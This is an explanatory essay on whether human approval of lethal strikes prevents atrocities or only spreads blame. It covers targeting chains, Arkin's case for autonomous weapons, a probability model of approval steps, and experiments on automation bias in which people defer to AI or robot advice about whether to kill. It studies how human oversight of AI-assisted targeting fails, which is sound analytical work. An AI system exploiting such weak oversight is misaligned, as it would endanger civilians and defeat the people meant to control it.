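# Human approval of lethal force: does it prevent atrocities or only spread the blame?

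## What human approval of lethal force is, and the two claims about it

Human approval of lethal force means that a named person must say yes before a soldier, an aircrew or a weapon system kills. Armed forces have long used some version of it because they operate through a chain of command, which runs from political leaders through generals and unit commanders to whoever fires. Human approval has drawn new attention since militaries began to buy software that finds and ranks targets, and weapons that can choose targets themselves. Ministers and generals who are asked about these tools usually promise that a human will stay involved.

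Some people expect the person who must approve lethal force to follow their conscience and sometimes refuse. Others expect that person to approve nearly every time and take the blame afterwards. Both can be right within the same army, because approvers differ in what they see, how long they have to decide, and the consequences they would face for refusing.

### From nomination to firing

Many people have a say in a planned air strike. Under American joint targeting doctrine, and with variations elsewhere, an analyst or a unit first nominates a target, such as a building that they believe holds an enemy headquarters. Intelligence staff check whether the building is what the nominator thinks it is. Planners then ask whether a strike would serve the commander's aims, and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when its members may fire) permit it. A military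 lawyer advises on that second question but usually does not decide it. Specialists estimate how many civilians a given bomb would probably kill, and a high estimate can mean that a more senior officer has to make the decision. A commander with the necessary authority approves the strike. A crew carries it out hours or days later, and can still abort if children walk into the street. If the target is moving or may disappear, the whole process can take only minutes, and one officer may do several of the jobs.

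An approval step is a point at which a named person must say yes. Most people in the chain are intermediaries, who pass on or approve an order that someone else gave and a third person will carry out. An intermediary rarely sees the target. The commander in the example judges a file containing some images, a map reference, a lawyer's note and a casualty estimate. If the analyst misidentified the building at the start, everyone later in the chain works from the same mistake unless someone goes back to the original evidence. Some forces also use a decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. In those forces, the file may begin with the software's output instead of an analyst's judgement.

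### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort human roles by their relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor vetoes it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, finds and attacks targets without supervision.

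The US Department of Defense uses similar categories with different names. Under its revised policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as some homing missiles do (DefenseScoop, 2023). An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input. The department counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous.

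These labels describe who must act for a strike to happen, but not that person's workload or how much time they have. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes the American general John Murray, who asked a military academy audience in 2021 whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions about a swarm of robots, and then asked, "Is it even necessary to have a human in the loop?" A person who must clear a hundred requests in a few minutes is in the loop, but may exercise less judgement than a supervisor on the loop who watches one weapon all afternoon.

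### Deliberate killing, reckless killing and the duty to refuse

A human approver can prevent a killing only if it looks wrong from what they can see. An atrocity is a grave unlawful killing or series of killings, usually of civilians or prisoners. American soldiers committed one in March 1968 at My Lai in Vietnam, where they shot hundreds of unarmed villagers and could see whom they were shooting. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, an attack that could happen without anyone involved intending to kill patients. Heller recounts in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the attackers mistook the hospital for a nearby Taliban base, and that a matching arch on both buildings reinforced the mistake, although arches are common in the region.

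The law also treats such cases differently. A commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake commits no crime, but one who sees a serious risk that the people below are civilians and attacks without making the checks that time allowed is reckless, and may break the law of war even without wanting to harm them.

An approver's conscience does little to prevent mistakes caused by bad information. An officer of perfect integrity will approve a strike on a hospital if it is wrongly listed as a command post, and a meticulous checker who would have caught that error may still pass on an order to shoot prisoners. Renic and Schwarz cite 2018 work by the analyst Larry Lewis, who traced nearly half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Many of those errors were presumably honest, so an approval step that screens only for deliberate wrongdoing would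 have missed them.

An approver has a legal duty to refuse the plainest crimes. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, which is so plainly criminal that obedience is no defence at trial. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, superior orders excuse a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Under command responsibility, superiors are separately liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented or punished.

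A soldier has a weaker legal basis for refusing an order that falls short of that threshold. American military courts presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys risks being wrong. A strike order with a bad map reference does not look criminal. The duty to refuse therefore supports an approver who is ordered to approve a massacre, but gives very little help to one who only doubts the intelligence.

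### The friction claim

The case for approval steps rests on moral friction, meaning the delay, doubt or refusal that a person's conscience puts between an order and a killing. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a passage Heller quotes that each time the use of force comes into question, "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". Otherwise, he wrote, killing becomes a mechanical process. He held this view even if a machine proved more accurate than a person. He argued elsewhere that someone facing a machine has no humanity on the other side to appeal to.

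Renic and Schwarz add that in war some doubt about who a target is nearly always remains, and that this doubt gives a person room to think again and step in. A targeting process that runs very smoothly removes these openings, which John Emery, a scholar they cite, calls "meaningful inefficiencies".

The claim can hold even if each approver would usually obey a criminal order. If each of five approvers independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single approver. Commanders who expect a refusal may also never give the order, and an order that involves many people leaves many witnesses.

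### The diffusion claim

That sum assumes that the approvers decide independently. If the third approver says yes because two colleagues already have, the third approval adds no protection. If approvers also feel less responsible because others share the decision, each one's chance of refusing drops as the chain grows. If that chance falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, five approvers together stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, of criminal orders, slightly less than the 10 per cent that one person who felt fully responsible would stop.

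That weakening is diffusion of responsibility. Renic and Schwarz draw on a 1973 essay on mass violence in which the psychologist Herbert Kelman described how it works. In his account, authorisation lets each person hand the moral question up to a superior, who hands it further up. Routine then breaks the work into small technical tasks, so that hardly anyone faces the question of whether to kill. Signing a form can easily become another such task. The strongest version of the claim is that extra approval steps make an atrocity easier to carry out, because they give everyone in the chain a colleague to rely on.

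Blame shifting is a separate charge. It happens after the killing, when blame moves from the person who decided on it to someone else, usually a subordinate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related pattern in automated systems. When such a system fails, a human operator with little real control takes the blame and so protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. The blame an approver receives may not reflect how responsible they felt. Someone who agonised over a decision can still be made the scapegoat, while someone who felt nothing may never be tried.

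*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, helps explain why human approval is described in such opposite ways. It lists distinct roles that people expect a human in the loop to play, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and bearing liability when something goes wrong. An approver needs time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse without ruining their career in order to slow a killing, but needs only to be named on the record to absorb liability. A force can therefore appoint someone who absorbs liability and slows nothing, and the arrangement will look the same on paper as one in which the approver can slow a killing.

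The two jobs can also support each other, since a person who expects to answer for a decision may examine it more carefully. Heller reports that telling people they will be held accountable improves their decisions somewhat but doesn't remove their biases. Fear of blame might equally lead an approver to keep good records without examining the decision more carefully.

### Arkin's argument that people are the problem

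The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers commit war crimes out of anger, fear and revenge, and that engineers can build robots that have none of these. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin claims that such robots could behave better than people, not that they would be perfect. If Arkin is right, removing people from the decision could reduce war crimes, and requiring human approval might let anger influence the decision again.

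Much of the psychological evidence for this position comes from Heller, who argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with a soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm, and that no such soldier exists. On a realistic shooting course, infantry under high stress fired at more targets, friend or foe, than infantry under low stress. Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit or kick non-combatants. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon does not "decide" anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and so a human has still decided to kill.

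People who supervise such a weapon do little better in Heller's account. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If they are warned about it, they may distrust the machine too much. Heller's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after operators ignored data from the ship's combat system that the aircraft was climbing. Heller proposes "meaningful human certification", which would move the human decision to a calmer time, before the fighting starts. People would then choose a lawful target or class of target and make sure that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers could.

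That proposal keeps the approval step but moves it. Most of Heller's studies concern people who make mistakes while shooting under pressure, and a commander who reads a target file two days ahead has more in common with Heller's programmers than with exhausted infantry. The argument is strongest against an approver who has only seconds to decide. The Norwegian cadets come closest to testing conscience, because they were given an order they could refuse, and their case is a bad sign for the friction claim. Heller's larger conclusion is a forecast that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

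Writing for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, Dawes (2022) responds to Arkin's argument in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes*. Dawes writes that decades of research on perpetrators found ordinary people inside systems that taught them to despise their victims, rather than a criminal personality. Autonomous weapons come out of such systems too, and they extend the reach of whoever commands them, including a commander who wants a massacre. Dawes also disputes how much emotion explains, arguing that most harm to civilians comes from mistakes and from "collateral damage" that armed forces have learned to treat as normal. Dawes gives no figures for this, though Lewis's finding on misidentification is consistent with it.

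Part of Dawes's reply is that people feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. Dawes fears that a weapon that picks its own targets turns killing into something its user merely allows. An officer who approves a strike without touching the weapon is in much the same position, even if the weapon is not autonomous.

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage lies behind many atrocities, but reply to Arkin that others were committed coldly. British forces in the Boer War swept the country in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Nazi camps sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders counted bodies, and their troops came to see anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. Without drawing a moral equivalence between genocide and autonomous weapons, Renic and Schwarz argue that a dispassionate process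 can strip its victims of individuality and its operators of judgement, and that the absence of anger is therefore a poor safeguard.

Their history is also a problem for the friction claim, because people filled every post in those systems and the killing went on. Renic and Schwarz concede that humans are not a foolproof check, but they say a person at least has the capacity to relent, which a machine lacks. We can't tell how often approvers use that capacity from cases chosen for their horror, because an order that somebody quietly refused left no massacre for historians to study.

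### What current rules promise

Official promises are looser than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued the main American text, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither edition makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and commentators keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that American policy does not contain. Australia's coalition partners use three different formulas, according to The Cove, an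 Australian Army website.

The 2023 edition requires approval mostly for weapons rather than for strikes. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a panel of three must approve it again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that protect a base or a ship from incoming missiles. These approvals are closer to Heller's certification than to Heyns's fresh decision each time.

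The 2023 wording may have changed since, because President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In July 2026, Tan argued for an update to the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means.

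The United States and China have also given different accounts of what their leaders said on the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes President Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" actions, so it is unclear whether the understanding covers an ordinary air strike. The word "involved" is vaguer still, since it could describe either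 an officer with the power to stop the strike or a clerk who logs it.

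## How to tell whether an approval step prevents unlawful killing

The friction claim and the diffusion claim differ largely over how many unlawful strikes an approval step prevents. That number depends on how many unlawful strikes people propose and what happens to those proposals.

### Four things that must happen

An approver stops an unlawful strike only if four things happen in turn:

- The strike reaches the approver before anyone fires (probability s).
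- The approver recognises it as unlawful (d, for detection).
- The approver refuses (f).
- The refusal holds (h), meaning that nobody overrules it or finds a way round it.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, f is the chance that an approver refuses a strike they have recognised as unlawful. The share of unlawful strikes that the approval step stops is therefore s × d × f × h.

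With the invented values s = 0.8, d = 0.3, f = 0.5 and h = 0.8, the product is 0.096, so the approval step stops about 10 per cent of unlawful strikes. If better evidence raised d to 0.9, the share would rise to about 29 per cent. If instead every approver had the courage to refuse whenever they saw a crime, f would be 1, but the share would reach only 19 per cent because approvers would still miss most crimes.

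Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a similar list for people who supervise AI systems. A supervisor needs knowledge of the situation (which corresponds to d), self-control and suitable intentions (f), and the power to change the outcome (mainly h). They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also argue that knowledge, self-control and the power to change the outcome together make a person morally responsible. On that view, an approver who can't see the evidence or stop the strike is a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame.

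Accounts of real targeting suggest why s and h are below 1. The geographer Craig Jones interviewed more than 60 military lawyers, commanders and others with targeting experience, mostly about American and Israeli operations. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, Jones writes that about 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014 were "dynamic", meaning they came up at short notice. Commanders sometimes decided on these targets without a lawyer because there was no time to ask one. The air operations centre in Qatar moved its lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so they could get there within minutes.

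Even when a lawyer arrived in time, the commander could ignore the advice. In Afghanistan, one lawyer made it "crystal clear" that a commander should not strike a convoy, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. Lawyers only advise, so this case illustrates how an objection can fail, but not how often a refusal fails when it comes from someone whose approval is required.

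Even when a strike request goes to every approver, they may have little time to recognise a problem. At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad, each official who had to clear a strike held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other. The commander authorised the strike once every paddle showed green, which sometimes took seconds.

Estimates of the four probabilities are more useful when made separately for each kind of unlawful killing, because one set of values for a whole army would hide large differences. For example, d is much higher for an order to shoot prisoners than for a reckless strike whose file looks complete.

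### How approval changes what people propose

People may propose fewer unlawful strikes if they expect someone to check, or more if they expect someone to share the blame. Let m be the number of unlawful strikes they propose with the approval step, divided by the number they would propose without it. If every proposed strike would go ahead without the approval step, the step multiplies the number of unlawful strikes carried out by m × (1 − s), where s is the share of unlawful proposals it stops.

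Deterrence makes m less than 1, and the comfort of shared blame makes it more than 1. In the first example above, where the approver stops about 10 per cent of unlawful strikes, a rise of about 11 per cent in unlawful proposals cancels the benefit. In the second, where the approver stops 29 per cent, the rise would have to be about 40 per cent. Deterrence can also make a weak check worthwhile. If m were 0.7, the approver in the first example would still stop only about 10 per cent of the unlawful strikes proposed, but the number carried out would fall by 37 per cent.

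Nobody has measured m for unlawful strikes, but research on corruption shows that it could go either way. *Monitoring Corruption* describes a field experiment in which the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned that a government audit was certain, instead of the usual 4 per cent chance. Engineers then independently estimated what each road should have cost. The share of missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. That is a ratio of about 0.69, even though many people considered the auditing agency itself corrupt. But an approver who only says no may deter much less than an auditor, who examines what people have already done and can expose them to punishment.

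Some laboratory evidence supports the worry that requiring joint decisions can encourage wrongdoing. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the common rule that two people must make a decision together, and found that it increased corrupt behaviour in a bribery game. The partners' messages showed that the wish to make money dominated their discussions. In *Easier together*, participants were more willing to engage in bribery, which needs a partner, than in embezzlement, which a person can commit alone, although the two games had equivalent outcomes. The study attributes the difference to shared responsibility. Other versions of these games have given mixed results, and all of them involve modest sums of money.

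Some lawyers in the Lieber Institute article described something similar in war. Commanders asked them "can we go ahead?", as if a lawyer could grant permission. One senior adviser felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders also came for moral absolution. This reassurance could raise m, but it could equally help a hesitant commander order a lawful strike. The interviews don't show which happened more often.

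An approval step may prevent some unlawful killings but encourage others by spreading the blame. Only evidence can show which effect is larger.

### Why a low refusal rate proves little

The rate at which approvers refuse strike requests does not show how many unlawful strikes they approve. Imagine two forces. In each, approvers receive 1,000 requests and refuse 20, all of them unlawful, so the refusal rate is 2 per cent. In the first force, those 20 were the only unlawful requests, perhaps because commanders knew that unlawful requests would be refused. In the second, 200 requests were unlawful, and the approvers passed 180 of them.

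Real data on search warrants in Utah present the same puzzle. A judge reviewing a warrant is in much the same position as a strike approver, because the police officer who wants the search also writes the file. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 applications. Judges eventually approved 98 per cent of those that officers did not withdraw. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within a minute.

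De Figueiredo and colleagues offer two explanations, and both can be true. Officers may almost never submit bad applications, or judges who read quickly may miss some of them. They think that judges missing bad applications explains part of the result, and when they read a random sample closely, they found cases where review had clearly failed. They also found that some judges approved nearly everything while others in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. But they had no measure of how many of the 33,000 applications met the legal standard, so they could not say how many the judges should have refused.

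Their data also show why a count of refusals can mislead about h. Judges denied or officers withdrew about 10 per cent of applications at first, and roughly seven in ten of those were approved after resubmission. One officer submitted the same application seventeen times. Some resubmissions presumably fixed a real fault, which is the purpose of review. Others may have succeeded through persistence or by reaching a more lenient judge. An army that counted only first refusals could not tell these cases apart.

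### Testing approvers with known-bad cases

An exercise can supply the missing measure because its organisers know which requests are unlawful. Suppose they mix 50 unlawful requests in with lawful ones, and approvers refuse 15 of the 50. The estimated catch rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 44 per cent. This figure estimates d × f, since an approver has to recognise the problem and then refuse. Organisers could estimate d and f separately by asking approvers what they noticed in the requests they approved. If s and h were both 0.8, the approval step would stop about 19 per cent of unlawful strikes, or between 12 and 28 per cent across the confidence interval.

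A catch rate also makes the refusal rate easier to interpret. Suppose approvers in real operations refuse 10 unlawful requests out of 1,000. If they catch 30 per cent of unlawful requests, they probably received about 33 and approved 23 of them. If they catch 95 per cent, they received only 10 or 11 and approved almost none. The second result would show that they were not approving requests automatically, but it would not prove that the approval step deterred commanders, who might have behaved lawfully anyway.

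Organisers also need to count mistaken refusals, because an approver who refused everything would catch all 50. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people search for cues that separate a problem from normal operation. Poor displays and too little time can both cause people to miss those cues.

Researchers have tested other kinds of review by planting errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a test in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read papers containing nine deliberate major errors and found, on average, about three or fewer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used planted defects to study programmers who check an AI agent's work. It distinguishes how thorough people thought they had been, what evidence they looked for, and whether they found and fixed the defect. Approvers' confidence and logs of their screen time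 correspond to the first two measures, and neither shows whether they would catch an unlawful strike.

Airport security has used such tests the longest. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Even with so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the catch rate is only about 1.5 to 12 per cent, so a small test can show that a check is very weak. But the testers knew the screening rules in detail, and the head of the screening agency had earlier called them "super terrorists". If test cases are harder than real ones, approvers will look worse than they are.

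Test results can also overstate how well people usually perform. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that checkpoint screeners caught more fake threats when local airport staff ran the tests than when outsiders did. At one airport, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials used the same bag every time. An officer in a military exercise may likewise guess that the exercise contains a trap.

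An exercise can also mislead by making unlawful requests too common. If half the requests are unlawful, it probably overstates what approvers would catch in war, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people are much more willing to answer that nothing is there when targets are rare, but found no reliable change in how well people can tell targets from other items. Professionals were not reliably less prone to this than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects,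 so the average may be too high, and a strike file differs from an X-ray image.

Regular testing might improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary searches. This helped participants find more of the ordinary targets, but a further experiment showed that the benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones. Approvers who practise only on massacres might therefore get no better at spotting a hospital listed as a headquarters. Many countries already project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage. An army would find this harder to do during live operations, because a fake strike request that nobody caught could send a bomb to a real address.

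### What evidence can inform each quantity

No experiment can observe atrocities directly. Researchers can't ask people to commit them, and an army can't knowingly let an unlawful strike go ahead to see who objects. Randomly assigning approvers to only some units would raise an ethical problem and require an impractical number of strikes. If one strike in a thousand were unlawful and approval cut that rate by a tenth, researchers would need about 1.5 million strikes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to establish which strikes were unlawful, which can take years.

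Researchers therefore have to estimate the quantities separately, often from evidence gathered for other purposes. The evidence on detection includes *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which participants classified aircraft before and after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Changes in real approval rules can show the combined effect of all five quantities on civilian deaths, though the fighting usually changes at the same time.

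| Quantity | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| s: the strike reaches the approver | Strike logs, investigations, interviews | Strikes that bypass approval may leave poor records |
| d: the approver recognises it as unlawful | Planted test cases, experiments on judging targets | People may expect a test, and bad cases are too common |
| f: the approver refuses | Obedience experiments, histories of soldiers who refused | Laboratory harm is milder, and quiet refusals leave few traces |
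| h: the refusal holds | Records of overruled and resubmitted requests | Armed forces keep many of these secret |
| m: the effect on proposals | Audit experiments, corruption games, changes in approval rules | Stealing differs from killing, and orders that nobody gave leave no record |

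## Whether the approver can recognise an unlawful strike

An approver's conscience can matter only if they notice that something is wrong. Most approvers work from reports by other people or machines, so their chance of recognising an unlawful strike depends on how good those reports are and how far they can check them.

### When every report agrees

In August 2009, Ray Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was about twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how he trusted them and authorised fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

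This was friendly fire and not a crime, but reports can mislead the approver of an unlawful strike in the same way. Ramos had the authority to refuse and took responsibility at once, but neither helped because all the reports agreed.

Agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it looks when the reports influence one another. If three observers each make a certain mistake one time in five, independently, all three will make it together less than one time in a hundred. If the second and third expect to see an enemy because they heard the first report over the radio, that chance can approach one in five. A strike file can have the same weakness when several entries come from one mistaken record.

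Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision.

### How speed and volume limit checking

An approver with 300 requests to clear in a twelve-hour shift would have 144 seconds for each. If a proper check of the images and the map reference took ten minutes, the approver could check only 72 requests, or 24 per cent. Even if the checks caught 80 per cent of the unlawful strikes among those requests, the approver would catch only about 19 per cent of all unlawful strikes, unless staff could pick out the riskiest files in advance.

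Software can reduce this burden. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that intelligence analysts typically watched drone video for sixteen hours a day before the Pentagon's Maven programme introduced AI to search it. Analysts also had to switch between eight disconnected screens. Such tired people are unlikely to be good checkers either.

Militaries can use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the software reportedly brought information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces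 attack thousands of targets in a short period.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that armed forces built their oversight around the speed of human decisions, but AI can reach a verdict faster than anyone can question it. Summers wants governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human, and to use AI to improve oversight.

Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September 2026, months after a missile struck a school in Minab, Iran. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), a hearing notice for the same day, lists five witnesses, including staff from Amnesty International,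 Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Campaigners have proposed limits that differ widely in strictness. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that the speed and scale of targeting must stay within what users can mentally handle. It also calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states agree on rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum decision window of five seconds, so that operators do not approve strikes without considering them. Five seconds might be enough to notice a child on live video, but not to find out that a building listed as a headquarters is now a clinic.

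### How often people follow wrong advice

Even approvers who have time to look may defer to a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested this in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, to match the cadets.

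Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change it. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Some of the harder rounds hid one of the three features completely.

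The advice varied in three ways. It came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice itself was either right or wrong. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participants received no advice. The main results come from the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI system:

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
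|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row are about twice the percentages in the second row because they cover only the half of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, while the second row covers all rounds. The estimates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

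The third row is meant to measure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The researchers conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, so someone who identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree seems to count as rejecting its advice. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so the 45 per cent amounts to roughly nine in ten of those rounds. Distrust alone is unlikely to explain a rate that high.

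The result on wrong advice is more informative and moderately encouraging. The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to switch to a wrong answer. Military training may explain this, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the adjusted estimates account for this.

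Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a human made little difference. The researchers see the greater reliance on tested advisers as a sign of well-judged trust, since people should rely more on a well-tested system. But the "extensively tested" advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others. An approver who trusts a system because it was tested is also relying on the tester's work.

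Cadets are not experienced officers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Classifying an aircraft put no civilians at risk and required no decision to kill, so the experiment cannot show how conscience would affect an approver's decision. The civilian participants did the experiment in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more common in between. The researchers think the comparison is still fair because the task does not depend on technical knowledge.

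The order of events may matter more for real approvals. Participants always committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approver usually opens a file in which the building is already labelled an enemy headquarters. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no warning.

### When people cannot check the advice

The civilian data came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore leave an approver overconfident, though the survey did not follow anyone through training. Among the cadets and matched civilians, background in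 AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

People deferred much more in experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each one as enemies or civilians. One image was shown again without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it had carried. A robot then gave its assessment, which disagreed with theirs at random in half the rounds. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

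The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's script included a warning that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Even so, when the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and reversed the decision to kill implied by their first identification 61.9 per cent of the time. First answers were 72.1 per cent accurate on average, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, close to chance, in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Most participants also deferred to the robot in a second experiment, which used virtual robots.

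Participants who changed their minds were about as unsure afterwards as before, so many seem to have deferred without being convinced. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, which may reflect some moral reluctance.

The 61.9 per cent cannot be compared directly with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, because it covers only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the cadet figure includes rounds in which the cadet had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the cadets could work out the answer from what they had seen, while Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory to set against the robot's opinion. The task did not copy military procedure and was not meant to, but an approver who receives a short summary without the original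 footage is in a similar position.

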